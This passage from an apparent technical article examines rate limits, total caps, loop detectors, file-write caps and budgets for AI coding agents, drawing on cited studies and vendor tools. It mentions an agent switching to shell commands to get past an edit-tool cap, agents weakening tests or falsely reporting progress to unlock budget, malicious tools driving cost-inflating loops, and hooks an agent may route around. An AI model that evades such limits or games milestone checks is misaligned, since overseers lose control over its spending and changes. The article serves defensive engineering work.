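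Tool servers rarely provide limits of their own. Zhang and colleagues scanned 3,830 public repositories of MCP servers and related connection code, collected up to March 2026, for limits on tokens, call rate, the number of turns or tool calls, and spending. Only 71 repositories (1.9%) had any of these safeguards, and none had all four. The search relied on patterns in the code, so it could have missed unusual implementations, but a manual check of 20 repositories with no detected safeguard found no missed ones.

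Better servers would help against accidents and sloppy tools, but an attacker who controls the server can remove the limit. Zhang and colleagues therefore assign the decision to the agent program, which can check the task, the budget and the accumulated context before it pays for another model call.

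## What does a limiter count, and what does each count miss?

The simplest method is a fixed window, in which the agent program counts the tool calls in each clock minute and resets the count to zero when the next minute begins. With a limit of 100 calls a minute, an agent can make 200 calls in two seconds without breaking the limit, 100 in the last second before 12:01 and 100 in the first second after it.

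### Windows, buckets and caps

A sliding window prevents this double burst. According to its *Rate Limiting* documentation, the TypeScript library ai-tool-guard wraps an agent's tools and keeps a list of the times of recent calls. When a new call arrives, the library deletes times at least a minute old and counts the rest. If the count has reached the maximum, it refuses the call. Otherwise it adds the current time to the list and runs the call. A call made at second 59 therefore counts until second 119, instead of dropping out when the minute changes.

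A sliding window of 100 a minute still lets all 100 calls through at once. A token bucket sets the size of a burst separately from the long-run rate. Its "tokens" are not the text tokens that a model reads, so "permits" is a clearer word. The bucket starts full, each call takes one permit, and new permits arrive at a steady rate. For a bucket that holds 20 permits and gains one every two seconds, the method looks like this:

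```
at the start:
    permits = 20
    last = current time in seconds
before each call:
    permits = the smaller of 20 and permits + (current time − last) / 2
    last = current time
    if permits is at least 1: subtract 1 and run the call
    otherwise: refuse the call
```

A token bucket that holds 20 permits and gains one every two seconds allows at most 20 + t/2 calls in t seconds, or 1,820 in an hour. An agent that calls a tool once a second empties the bucket in about 40 seconds, and after that every other call fails. An agent that calls once every three seconds never empties it, because the bucket gains 1.5 permits for each one the agent uses, so that agent can make 1,200 calls an hour for as long as it runs.

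A total cap needs only a counter that doesn't reset until the run ends. The table compares a cap of 200 calls with three rate limits that each allow about 30 calls a minute.

| Method | Most calls in two seconds | Most calls in an hour | Loop with one call every three seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, 30 a minute | 60 | 1,830 | Never stops |
| Sliding window, 30 a minute | 30 | 1,800 | Never stops |
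| Bucket of 20 permits, one more every two seconds | 21 | 1,820 | Never stops |
| Total cap of 200 | 200 | 200 | Stops after 10 minutes |

The three rate limits differ in how they handle bursts, which matters for protecting a database or an outside service from overload. They allow almost the same hourly total, and none of them ends the slow loop. Even the limit of three deletions a minute that ai-tool-guard's documentation recommends against runaway loops would allow 1,440 deletions in eight hours. A cap on total calls is therefore needed as well. With only that cap, an agent could use up 200 calls within seconds, before anyone could notice.

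### Microsoft's toolkit as an example

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (April 2026) announced a set of open-source controls for AI agents that includes both kinds of limit. The toolkit's *Rate Limiting* tutorial sets a total cap with one line in a policy file, `max_tool_calls: 3`. In the example, the first three calls run and the fourth and fifth fail.

The toolkit's policy evaluator doesn't enforce the number in that line, so the developer's own program has to read it, count the calls and stop at the limit. A developer who adds the line but not the counter has no cap, even though the policy file lists one. In the tutorial, the count is an ordinary program variable, so restarting the program would reset it to zero.

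The rate limit is a token bucket, which the tutorial sets to three permits, with one added each second. Microsoft suggests using both the total cap and the bucket in production, the cap as a safety net and the bucket to smooth the flow of calls.

A second tutorial, Microsoft's *Kill Switch & Rate Limiting*, gives default rate limits for four levels of trust. A standard agent gets 20 requests a second, with bursts of up to 40. A new or untrusted agent gets the strictest limit, 5 a second with bursts of up to 10. Even at that rate, an agent could make 15,000 calls in 50 minutes, about as many as the accounting agent in Mandiant's case study made. These defaults can protect a server from overload, but they are far too loose to catch most runaway agents.

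The toolkit also lets the developer make a single call use more than one permit. If starting a subagent uses 10 permits from the 20-permit bucket described earlier, the agent could start two subagents at once and at most 182 in an hour, compared with 1,820 ordinary calls.

A bucket limits an agent only while the program keeps track of how many permits are left. When the toolkit moves an agent to a different trust level, it gives the agent a new, full bucket, so each move allows another burst. Resetting a total cap this way would be much worse, because the agent would get its whole allowance again.

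### Detecting repeated calls

The number of calls doesn't show whether an agent is making progress, so some agent programs look for repetition. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) turns each tool's name and arguments into a short fingerprint and compares it with those of the last 20 calls. Its developers added this after watching agents get stuck in loops, such as repeatedly trying to read a file that didn't exist. Fingerprint matching catches these loops within three repetitions, whereas the cap on iterations allowed many more calls before stopping them.

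A duplicate detector misses loops in which the calls differ. Suppose an agent can't find a database password and searches for "database password missing", then "db credentials not set", then eight more variations. The detector passes all ten searches because their fingerprints differ, whereas a cap of five searches would stop the agent halfway. The detector would also miss the loop caused by the padded search results described earlier, which kept sending the agent to the next page, because each request has a new page number.

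The detector can also miss a long cycle. If it needs three matching fingerprints among the last 20 calls, a cycle of ten different calls never triggers it, because only two copies of each call fit in that window. The 14 malicious tools that Lee and colleagues built would be enough for a cycle of that length.

OpenRouter, a company that gives programs access to many models, describes a detector in *Doom-Loop Detection* that handles some of these cases. Calls to other tools don't reset a tool's count, but a change in its inputs does. A developer can tell the detector which inputs matter, so that it ignores a changing timestamp or treats "Cats" and " cats " as the same search. That wouldn't help with the ten password searches, because their words differ. The detector is off by default. With the recommended settings, it records the second repetition, blocks the third and ends the run at the sixth.

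A limiter can also stop useful repetition. A coding agent reruns the same tests after every edit, and it may check every minute whether a build has finished. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), a benchmark of defects in how coding agents work, excludes from its duplicates any test reruns, commands whose results change over time and deliberate batch work. OpenRouter lets developers exempt a tool altogether, but it then misses loops that use only that tool, so the tool needs its own cap.

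Comparing results as well as calls is another way to reduce false stops. The *Agent Stuck Detector* in OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, looks for the same action producing the same result at least four times, for three or more repeated errors, and for two actions that alternate for at least six cycles. If an edit changes the test results, the rerun no longer matches. However, a test report that includes run times may differ every time, so an exact comparison would miss a real loop.

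*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measures how common exact repetition is. It defines a loop as a call with the same arguments and result as an earlier one. On CodeGym, a benchmark of tasks that take many tool calls, the small model Qwen3-8B looped in 29% of tasks when it kept its full history and in 57% when the program summarized the history at 4,096 tokens. To test the cause, the researchers removed the record of the latest call from 300 histories. The model then repeated that call 49% of the time, compared with 3% when the record was present. Summarizing the history, or compaction, saves tokens but can also cause repetition that wastes them. A coding agent with a much larger context compacts far less often, so the effect is probably smaller.

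They also tried a blocker that refuses an exact repeat and returns the earlier result. In 71% of tasks, the model still proposed a call it had already made, compared with 70% without the blocker. Average steps per task fell only from 15.0 to 14.7, and tokens per task rose slightly, from 23,900 to 24,900. As with any pre-tool check, refused requests still use tokens, so a program that limits spending has to count them too.

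Warnings sometimes work better. *RADAgent* (2026), which runs DNA-sequencing software with open models, detects a repeated call and tells the model to write its summary instead. This ended 12 of 14 loops, and the other two continued until they reached the cap on calls. Fourteen loops from six sessions are too few to tell us much about the success rate elsewhere, but the two failures show why a loop detector also needs a cap on total calls.

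### Calls, tokens, money, time, files and bytes

Each unit measures some kinds of excess well and others hardly at all. The table's three illustrative cases use the 10,000-token starting prompt, 2,000-token tool results and cached prices from the earlier cost example, and again exclude output costs. Each file is 4 KB, and each search takes three seconds.

| Unit | A script rewrites 250 files | Ten reworded searches | A build hangs for an hour |
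|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Input tokens | 10,000 | 190,000 | 10,000 |
| Input cost | $0.05 | $0.17 | $0.05 |
| Time | 2 seconds | 30 seconds | 1 hour |
| Files written | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| Bytes written | 1 MB | 0 | 0 |

A cap on calls doesn't account for the size of each call. A token budget does, but some kinds of token are more expensive than others. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave each agent 5 million weighted tokens, counting an output token as two ordinary input tokens and a cached token as a tenth of one. Such weights depend on the provider. At the Claude Opus 5.5 prices given earlier, a cached token costs a twentieth as much as an ordinary one.

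Money can combine tokens with tools that charge per use. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), which studied search agents, defines the total as:

total cost = token cost + c₁P₁ + c₂P₂ + … + c_K P_K

Here c is the number of calls to each of K tools and P is that tool's price per call. Money is the best unit for controlling a bill but not for limiting damage, since listing a directory and deleting it both have a price of zero when the shell command runs on the developer's own machine.

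A time limit is the only one of the six that stops the hanging build, which makes no further calls and uses no further tokens. How much an agent can do in that time varies. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), tools took 54% to 73% of the running time, and three Qwen models made a median of 6.0 to 7.2 model calls a minute, or roughly 360 to 430 an hour. A faster model or test suite would allow more, so a time limit that is safe today may become looser after an upgrade.

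None of these four units covers what happens on the disk. *Beyond Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a personal blog about Codex, lists disk space, disk activity, processes, network use and the capacity of automated test servers as resources that a token budget leaves out. A coding agent's job is to change files, so the number of files and bytes it writes is an obvious choice for a limit, but both are harder to count than they seem.

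### What a cap on file writes protects

A cap on file writes limits how much of a project one bad run can change. If an agent misunderstands a naming rule and applies it everywhere, a cap of 100 files leaves at most 100 files to repair. The cap doesn't limit how harmful each change is, and one altered line in the file that checks passwords can do more harm than 100 misspelled comments.

A cap can also keep a change small enough for someone to read. Developers usually review an agent's work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that joins the main code only after approval. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared 31,268 closed pull requests from agents with 6,135 from people. The median agent pull request changed 3 files and 90 lines, and the median human one changed 4 files and 88 lines. A cap of 100 files would allow most ordinary work, but it would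 also allow a 99-file change, which has 33 times as many files as the median agent pull request.

Some evidence suggests that large changes do worse in review. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests from agents, and the rejected or abandoned ones tended to change more lines and files. The differences were modest, at 0.17 for lines and 0.10 for files on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means no overlap. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Destefanis and colleagues that found larger changes merged less often for every agent. In the comparison of agents and people, however, the number of files was not significantly associated with merging once the analysis accounted for the number of commits, or saved steps. Large changes may also come from harder tasks. None of these studies tested a cap, so they support keeping changes small where possible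 but not any particular limit.

Legitimate work can exceed almost any cap. Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does, and even a simple refactor, such as renaming a function that 250 other files use, means editing 251 files. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) found signs that agents also refactor nearby code while adding a feature or fixing a bug, so even a request that sounds narrow can produce a wide change. A cap low enough to contain a bad bug fix will also stop legitimate refactoring.

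A limiter that protects the disk has to count bytes, because a single file can fill it. A user of the code editor Cursor reports in a forum post, *Cursor fills /tmp with ~2.9 GB cursor-sandbox-cache*, that the editor's cache used up most of a small in-memory temporary disk. Unrelated shell commands then failed because the shell couldn't create its own temporary files. In another post, *pack eating up disk space*, a user reports that the store of snapshots for undoing changes grew past 300 GB within minutes. These are individual reports, but they show that the agent program can fill a disk without the model requesting a write.

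### Why counting edits misses files

The easiest way to count file writes is to count calls to the agent's edit tool. This overstates the size of some changes, because 40 small edits to one file count as 40. More seriously, it misses files that the agent changes without the edit tool. A single `sed -i` command in the shell can rename a function in 250 files, yet a counter on the edit tool records no edits and a counter on the shell records one command. An agent that has reached the cap on its edit tool may well try a shell command next, just to finish the job.

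Claude Code's undo feature has the same gap. According to Anthropic's *File checkpointing*, it backs up files before the Write, Edit and NotebookEdit tools change them. It doesn't undo changes made by `sed -i` unless one of those tools had also modified the file in the main conversation. Anthropic also says that rewinding usually doesn't restore files that subagents edited, and recommends Git for those.

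Reading a shell command before it runs helps only when its effects are clear from its text. Prempti, an experimental project from the developers of the security monitor Falco, intercepts each of Claude Code's tool calls and allows it, refuses it or asks the user. Its default rules check what a call would touch, such as credentials or files outside the project. CNCF, the foundation behind Falco, says Prempti was introduced on May 12, 2026.

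In *Introducing Prempti*, Grasso explains that Prempti intercepts the tool calls an agent declares, not the operations those calls then cause. If an agent writes a program, compiles it and runs it, Prempti receives the text of the two commands, "gcc main.c -o main" and "./main". It gets no information about what the program does once it starts, which could be writing one file or 100,000. Grasso also warns that Prempti is not a sandbox, since an agent may find a route that the hook doesn't cover.

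Microsoft's toolkit has a similar boundary. Agentic AI's *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a third-party guide, explains that the toolkit works inside the Python program, not in the operating system's kernel, and that Microsoft recommends running agents in separate containers. Any counter at the tool level has this weakness. But it also has the best information about intent, because it has access to the requesting agent's identity and the request's arguments. It can also block the request before anything changes.

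### Quotas, system monitoring and undo

With a disk quota, the operating system caps the data stored by any program, so a script can't get around the limit by avoiding the edit tool. A quota is a good defence against a full disk, but it doesn't measure whether a change is good or bad. Overwriting a file with garbage of the same length uses no extra space, and deleting a project frees some.

Disk quotas and file-size checks can also miss heavy writing, because they measure only what is on the disk now. In June 2026, Notebookcheck reported that a user had traced heavy disk activity to Codex's own diagnostic log. The drive had absorbed about 37 TB of writes in 21 days, a rate of about 640 TB a year, which is more than a typical drive's lifetime rating. No tool call requested these writes. The log stayed fairly small because Codex kept deleting old entries. *The 640 TB Silent Killer* (Vaughan,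 2026) reports about 36,000 new rows every 15 seconds and a maximum of about 680,000 rows, which means Codex replaced the whole log about every five minutes. Only a count of bytes written over time would have caught the problem. *Do AI Coding CLI Tools Destroy SSDs?* (Classmethod, 2026) says that by June 23 OpenAI had merged changes that should cut the logging by about 85%, but had not fully fixed the bug.

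Operating-system monitoring can provide that count. Grasso recommends Falco's kernel monitoring on Linux for following what a program does after it starts. Such a monitor can record writes from scripts, compilers and background processes, but most of those writes are harmless. Installing a project's libraries can create thousands of files, and so can a build, so a useful cap would have to apply only to the source directories. Monitoring also doesn't stop the writes unless a rule ends the process, and some files will already have changed by then.

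Version control lets a developer undo an agent's changes but doesn't limit them. If the project was committed to Git before the run, the developer can list and restore every tracked file that changed, whichever tool changed it. For mistakes within a project, this is often more useful than a write cap because it doesn't interrupt legitimate refactoring. It doesn't help with files outside the project, files that Git was told to ignore, or changes to a live database.

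Recovering files from Git can also fail if the agent deletes the history. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports of GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleting files. Most often, Codex was running with full access and no sandbox. The model tried to set up a temporary home directory by redefining the variable that points to the user's home directory, and deleted the real one by mistake. A Git project stored there would be lost along with its history, unless a copy existed elsewhere. A cap on files written doesn't count this deletion, because the command writes nothing.

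### Counting the result in GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs coding agents as automated jobs on GitHub, avoids much of this difficulty by counting changes at the end. The agent has read-only access to GitHub and records its proposed changes. A separate job with write permission then turns them into a pull request. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* lists default limits of 100 different files and 1,024 KB per pull request. The file count comes from the patch, the list of differences between the old and new code, so a file counts once whether the agent changed it with an edit tool, a shell command or a script.

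Operators can raise the limits. GitHub gives the example of a workflow that routinely updates about 250 generated files and needs a maximum of 300. The limits apply to each pull request separately. The default is one pull request per run, but an operator who allows three, with up to 100 files each, allows 300 files in total. The count excludes anything the agent wrote and then deleted, so it protects the project and the reviewer but not the disk on the agent's machine.

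Besides limiting patch size, GitHub by default refuses any patch that touches certain protected files, including dependency lists, agent instructions and automated job configuration. A one-line change to one of these files could let an attacker run code later, and no reasonable cap on files or bytes would block a change that small.

Other limits cover what the agent may do on GitHub. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* allows each run to create one issue (an entry in the project's task list). According to GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls*, a run may also start only one other workflow and assign work to only one other agent. If each agent could start three more, the third generation would have 27 new agents. With a limit of one, each generation has only one new agent, which prevents exponential growth but doesn't end the chain.

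A rule against self-triggering deals with one common kind of chain. If a workflow runs whenever someone opens an issue, and its agent opens an issue when it finishes, each run starts the next. GitHub prevents this by not starting workflows in response to events from its built-in automation account. The rule covers only that account, so a workflow that posts under another account may lose the protection.

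GitHub also runs only one agent job at a time for each AI engine and stops the agent after 20 minutes by default. These limits slow a series of short runs but don't cap their number. To do that, an operator can set a date after which the workflow no longer runs, or limit how often each user may start it, for example to five times an hour. By default, the per-user limit exempts everyone with write access, so it restricts strangers on a public project but not a maintainer's faulty script, unless the operator removes the exemption.

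## How are per-tool and global limits chosen?

A limit that is too low causes false stops, meaning that it halts legitimate work. A limit that is too high lets a runaway do more damage before it ends. No value avoids both problems entirely, so the choice depends on how often each happens and what it costs. For a limit L, the average loss per run is:

q·D(L) + (1 − q)·s(L)·F

Here q is the share of runs that become runaways, D(L) is the damage a runaway does before it reaches the limit L, s(L) is the share of legitimate runs that the limit stops, and F is the loss from one false stop. Raising L increases D and reduces s.

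### How often plausible limits stop good work

A limit set at a round number can be badly wrong. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, made 2,700 runs of the model Kimi K3 on five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues with hidden tests. The first limit, 60 turns, cut off 112 runs. When Smékal repeated those runs with a limit of 120 turns, 108 completed. The lower limit affected runs with short task descriptions most, because the agent needed more turns when it had less information.

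A limit based on data can also be too tight. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested a method by Gao and Peng that caps turns at the 75th percentile of earlier runs. On recorded runs of the model Qwen3.6-27B, the cap saved 13% to 21% of the cost but lost 8 to 16 percentage points of solved tasks. Submitting whatever code the agent had at the cap reduced the loss to at most 4.3 points. A safety limit should rarely affect normal work, so the 75th percentile, which a quarter of earlier runs exceeded, is much too low.

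When several limits apply, one of them may cause nearly all the stops. *CodeClash* (2025), a benchmark in which models improve competing programs over several rounds, allowed 30 turns and $1 per round. Some models often ran out of turns, but runs almost never reached the dollar limit, so adjusting only that limit would have had almost no effect.

### Per-tool limits and the global limit

A per-tool limit should depend on how much harm one call can do and how easily someone can undo it. Reading a file changes nothing, so a high limit is fine. Editing a file under version control is usually easy to reverse. Nobody can unsend an email to a customer, so even five an hour may be too many. If a single call could destroy a production database, no such call is safe without a person's approval.

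PolicyLayer's *Your Coding Agent Can Delete Any File on Disk* gives example limits for an MCP server that handles files. Reads have no limit of their own. Writing files, editing files and creating directories are each limited to 30 calls an hour, and moving files is limited to 15 an hour because moves are harder to undo. A global limit of 120 calls a minute covers all tools. PolicyLayer sells this kind of control and gives no measurements to support the numbers, but it makes sense to limit moves more than writes, and writes more than reads.

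Separate per-tool limits also add up. In PolicyLayer's example, an agent could make 105 changes an hour without exceeding any per-tool limit. Five tools limited to 100 calls an hour each still permit 500 calls an hour in total. A loop that moves between tools can therefore run for a long time while every per-tool count looks normal, as in the attack that passes an agent from one tool to another.

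A global limit catches such a loop only if it is lower than the sum of the per-tool limits. It can usually be set that low without stopping many normal runs, because a normal run doesn't use every tool heavily at the same time. In the five-tool example, a global limit of 250 calls an hour would leave room for two tools at their maximum and some use of the others. PolicyLayer's global limit is much looser, at 7,200 calls an hour. It would stop the accounting agent described earlier but not an agent that reads a file every second.

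A global limit can't replace per-tool limits, because it counts all calls equally. With only a global limit of 250 calls, an agent could send 250 emails.

### Setting a limit from a log

The best starting point is a log of normal work, divided by task type. The invented log below covers one month, and the initial limit for each task type is 25% above its 99th percentile.

| Task type | Runs | Median tool calls | 99th percentile | First limit |
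|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 600 | 18 | 120 | 150 |
| New feature | 300 | 45 | 260 | 325 |
| Refactoring | 100 | 90 | 620 | 775 |

If the log weren't divided by task type, a single limit would have to be about 775 calls to avoid stopping the refactoring runs. A bug-fixing agent stuck in a loop could then make five times as many calls as it could under a limit set for bug fixing.

The log has to include long runs that failed for ordinary reasons, such as hitting an old limit. *TurnCost* (2026) describes a public collection of agent runs that leaves these out, which cuts off the longest part of the distribution. A team that did the same would see only runs that fitted under its old limit and might conclude that the limit was generous. The team should remove runaways from the log, but only after checking that they really were runaways.

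The next step is a trial in log-only mode, in which the agent program records when a run would have reached its limit but lets it continue. A much higher limit, such as 1,000 calls, should stay active during the trial because log-only mode doesn't stop any runs.

Suppose the trial includes 300 bug fixes and eight of them pass 150 calls. A developer reads the eight logs and finds that two were loops and six were legitimate. The false-stop rate is 2% (6 of 298, excluding the two loops). This is higher than the old log suggested because the team had moved its tests to a slower server, and the agent kept checking whether they had finished.

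Because every run continued, the same log can also be used to work out what other limits would have done. The table assumes that a false stop costs $15 of developer time and that each loop makes one tool call per model call. It uses the cached input prices from the earlier cost example.

| Limit | False stops | Cost of false stops | Input cost of the two loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 6 | $90 | $12.50 | $102.50 |
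| 200 | 1 | $15 | $20.64 | $35.64 |
| 300 | 0 | $0 | $42.92 | $42.92 |

A limit of 200 is the cheapest of the three. If each call in a loop also did $1 of damage elsewhere, the totals would be $402.50, $435.64 and $642.92, and the limit of 150 would be best. This is why tools that can do damage get tighter limits. The team could also stop counting checks on a running test, which would remove most of the false stops without raising the limit for everything else.

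Yang and colleagues explain that this kind of replay works because a rule that only ends a run has no effect on anything before that point, so a complete recording shows what the rule would have done. Replay also needs far less data. In one of their comparisons, detecting a two-point change in solved tasks took 56 tasks with replay and 1,184 with separate runs. But replay can't test a limit that makes the agent wait or shows it the remaining budget, as *CodeClash* did after every step, because the agent may then behave differently.

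After the trial, the team enforces the limit and keeps counting false stops. It should repeat the measurement when it changes the model, the tools or the kind of work, since any of these can change the length of a normal run.

### What real logs look like

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 Claude Code and Codex sessions from the daily work of 43 developers. A request covers everything the agent does in response to one user message, and a session can contain many requests. Session costs are calculated at list prices.

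| Quantity | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per request | 2 | 30 | 113 |
| Tool calls per session | 25 | 176 | 1,438 |
| Cost per request | $0.33 | $2.44 | $9.33 |
| Cost per session | $0.61 | $13.40 | $178 |

A session budget set at the 99th percentile of session spending would let a runaway session spend $178, almost 300 times the median. The percentile reflects normal spending and doesn't account for how much the owner can afford to lose. One solution is to set a budget of about $10 per request and base the session budget on the acceptable loss. The few sessions that legitimately need more can be given a higher budget on request.

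These percentiles come from people who build and study computer systems, so they are more useful for checking another team's limits than for setting them. A company whose agents mostly update dependencies may have a much narrower distribution.

### Several limits at once

False stops accumulate as limits multiply. If ten limits each wrongly stop 1% of runs, and do so independently, the share of runs that at least one of them stops is:

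1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096, or 9.6%

Limits overlap because a long run tends to use more calls, tokens and money. If ten limits each wrongly stop 1% of runs, the total could range from 1%, if they all stop the same runs, to 10%, if they never overlap. The trial should therefore count the runs that at least one limit would stop, as well as the false stops for each limit.

For ten independent limits to wrongly stop only about 1% of runs combined, each can wrongly stop only about 0.1%. Confirming a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs with no false stops, because if n independent runs produce none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The 100 refactoring runs in the invented log could show no false stops even if the true rate were 3%. A small team can't tune ten limits this precisely and is better off with a few that cover its most serious risks.

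The same calculation applies when one limit covers many requests. In Zhu and colleagues' data, a session at the 90th percentile has 18 requests. If a limit stops 1% of requests at random, a session of that length has about a 17% chance of at least one interruption.

### Why the cost of a run is hard to predict

An operator could set each task's budget from a forecast. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this might work in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, using eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model attempted the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified four times in OpenHands.

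Some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same task, though on average the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. A limit has to allow for the extremes, and a budget based on one cheap run could easily stop the next one.

Each model also inspected a task and predicted its own token use before starting. The correlation between predicted and actual use was never higher than 0.39, so even the best predictions accounted for only about 15% of the variation in actual use. All the models tended to underestimate, especially for input tokens. A budget set at the agent's own estimate would therefore stop a lot of legitimate work.

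Forecasting cost less than 6% as much as the task itself with GPT-5.2, but more than twice as much as the task with two older Claude models. Jiaxin Pei, one of the study's researchers, says in Smith (2026), *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*, that people currently see token costs only "after everything is done."

Expert estimates of how long a task will take don't reliably predict its token use. Among tasks that experts rated as taking less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. A developer who sets a low token limit for "easy" tasks will sometimes set it too low, for reasons that aren't visible in the request.

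The study offers some support for caps. When Bai and colleagues compared the four runs on each problem, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. The expensive runs also contained more repeated views and edits of the same files. Stopping an unusually expensive run may therefore sacrifice less accuracy than its cost suggests, although the study didn't test a cap.

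A trial run seems to predict cost better than the agent's own estimate does. Smékal used four tasks to learn which prompts and thinking levels tended to cost more, then predicted the costs of a fifth. The typical error was 161% without running the new task and 36% after one trial run, which cost 11 cents on average. Multiplying the prediction by 1.9 covered the average cost in 90% of combinations of prompt and thinking level.

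This could work well for a recurring job, such as a nightly update, but for a single bug fix, the trial run might itself finish the task. The 1.9 margin covers average costs and comes from only five tasks and one model, so a budget for individual runs would need a larger margin.

### Thresholds that researchers have tested

Zhang and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on specific values. They set strict, moderate and relaxed limits on prompt size, growth, number of calls and spending.

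| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens per session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Prompt tokens per turn | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Growth since the previous turn, in tokens | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Growth as a multiple of the first prompt | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Consecutive turns with tool calls | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls per turn | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tool calls in total | 10 | 15 | 30 |
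| Money | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The growth rule stops a run if the prompt grows by more than the number of tokens in the table, or by more than both 2,000 tokens and the multiple of the first prompt. At the moderate setting, the rule stops a run that starts with 500 tokens if the prompt grows by more than 2,000 in one turn, and a run that starts with 10,000 if it grows by more than 10,000.

All three settings stopped all 41 recorded attacks in which costs built up over several turns. In a later test with a revised rule on consecutive turns, the growth rule acted first in 40 of the 41 attacks and the prompt-size limit in the other. These replays therefore support the growth rule but provide little evidence that the limits on calls and spending are set at the right values.

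The moderate growth rule caused two false triggers in 1,050 benign runs, or 0.19%. These runs repeated the same 210 scenarios on five combinations of provider and model, so they are less informative than 1,050 different tasks. Both false triggers came from very small first prompts, which made ordinary growth look large by comparison. Treating every first prompt as at least 768 tokens removed both false triggers but raised the average share of an attack that got through from 4.13% to 5.05%.

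Zhang and colleagues compared this adjusted growth rule with a simple ceiling of 20,000 prompt tokens. The ceiling also stopped the attacks without a false trigger, but it acted at turn 4.67 on average, compared with 2.33 for the growth rule, and let 26.1% of the attack through. Measuring growth worked better here, at least against attacks that return large results early.

The limit on consecutive turns did much worse. At the moderate setting of five, it interrupted all 60 workflows of 8 to 12 steps at turn 6, because a task that needs eight turns in a row can't finish in five. Checking a log of normal runs would have revealed the problem before anyone enforced the limit.

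A revised rule accounted for context growth before stopping a long sequence. It interrupted none of the 60 workflows and, together with the other limits, still stopped all 41 attacks. However, the researchers had used those 60 workflows to design the rule, so it needs a test on new ones. The $0.10 limit still stopped seven of the 60 workflows.

### Releasing money as work is verified

Zhang and colleagues tried releasing the budget in stages to avoid stopping useful work at $0.10. Each task had ten milestones. The agent started with $0.10, and the limit rose to $0.13 after seven milestones and to $0.16 after all ten, which left money for the final answer. The agent program checked the milestones itself, because a model or a malicious tool could falsely report progress.

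An experiment compared staged release with a fixed $0.10 cap on 24 tasks, using Mistral Small 4 with the other limits switched off. The agent completed 22 tasks with staged release and 13 with the fixed cap. The fixed cap interrupted nine tasks, while the staged limit interrupted none. The average cost per task was $0.113 with staged release and $0.099 with the fixed cap.

Part of the advantage may come from the larger budget. The experiment didn't test a fixed $0.16 cap, under which agents might have completed just as many legitimate tasks. The progress check is meant to deny runaways the extra $0.06, but this comparison contained no runaways.

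The order of the runs also affected how many tasks succeeded. Under the fixed cap, 4 of 12 succeeded when its run came first, and 9 of 12 when it came second and could use the cache left by the other run. Under staged release, 11 of 12 succeeded in either order. When a dollar limit is close to the normal cost, success can therefore depend on whether the cache is warm.

In coding, an obvious milestone is a test that used to fail and now passes. The agent must not be able to change that test, or it could earn money by weakening it. The agent's own tests are also unreliable evidence. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs in which the agent's tests passed. Some legitimate work, such as investigating a bug that appears once a week, has no clear milestones.

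A simpler method is to extend the limit once without checking anything. *EET* (2026) describes a version that starts at the 25th percentile of earlier turn counts and allows an extension to the 50th. Even the extended limit would be too low for half of those earlier runs. An agent stuck in a loop would also get the extension as easily as one doing useful work.

A system can also stop runs that look likely to fail. *StopLoss* (2026) trained a small model to estimate the chance of failure from recent actions. The model stopped 35 of 69 failing runs, and monitoring all 213 runs in the test cost $0.15. Stopping runs early could save money, but this model missed about half of the failures, so it can't replace a hard limit.

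*Continue or Restart?* (2026) also warns that such a monitor may learn which tasks are difficult without learning which attempts are going wrong. It would then look accurate across a whole benchmark while giving every attempt at the same task the same score. Used as a limit, it would cut off hard tasks even when the agent was doing well.

### Why these values don't transfer to long coding runs

The 1,050 benign runs averaged about three turns each (3,342 in total), and the longer workflows had 8 to 12 steps. By contrast, *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports that coding tasks in one agent often took more than ten minutes and automated research tasks could take several hours.

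The median session in Zhu and colleagues' data had 25 tool calls, above the tested moderate limit of 15, and cost $0.61, above the relaxed limit of $0.50. The median model call reread about 119,000 tokens, above the relaxed prompt limit of 100,000 per turn. Even the relaxed limits would therefore interrupt a great deal of ordinary coding.

The growth rule may transfer better. In Zhu and colleagues' data, steps that increased the context added about 1,800 tokens on average, well below the moderate limit of 10,000. But a single long build log could easily exceed that limit in a legitimate run.

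A longer run also gives a rule more chances to trigger by mistake. The 1,050 benign runs had 2,292 turns on which the growth rule could act, and it wrongly stopped two runs. If false triggers occurred at random, on average once every 1,146 turns, a 500-turn run would have about a 35% chance of a false stop. The real rate could be much lower because both false triggers came from tiny first prompts, but we can't tell from the 0.19% of benign runs that were wrongly stopped.

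Long runs also include events that are rare in short tasks, such as compaction, which Zhu and colleagues found in 9.7% of sessions. Compaction shortens the context, which frees room under a limit on current prompt size but doesn't reduce the money already spent. A rule that measures growth has to handle the sudden drop and the rapid growth that may follow as the agent rereads files.

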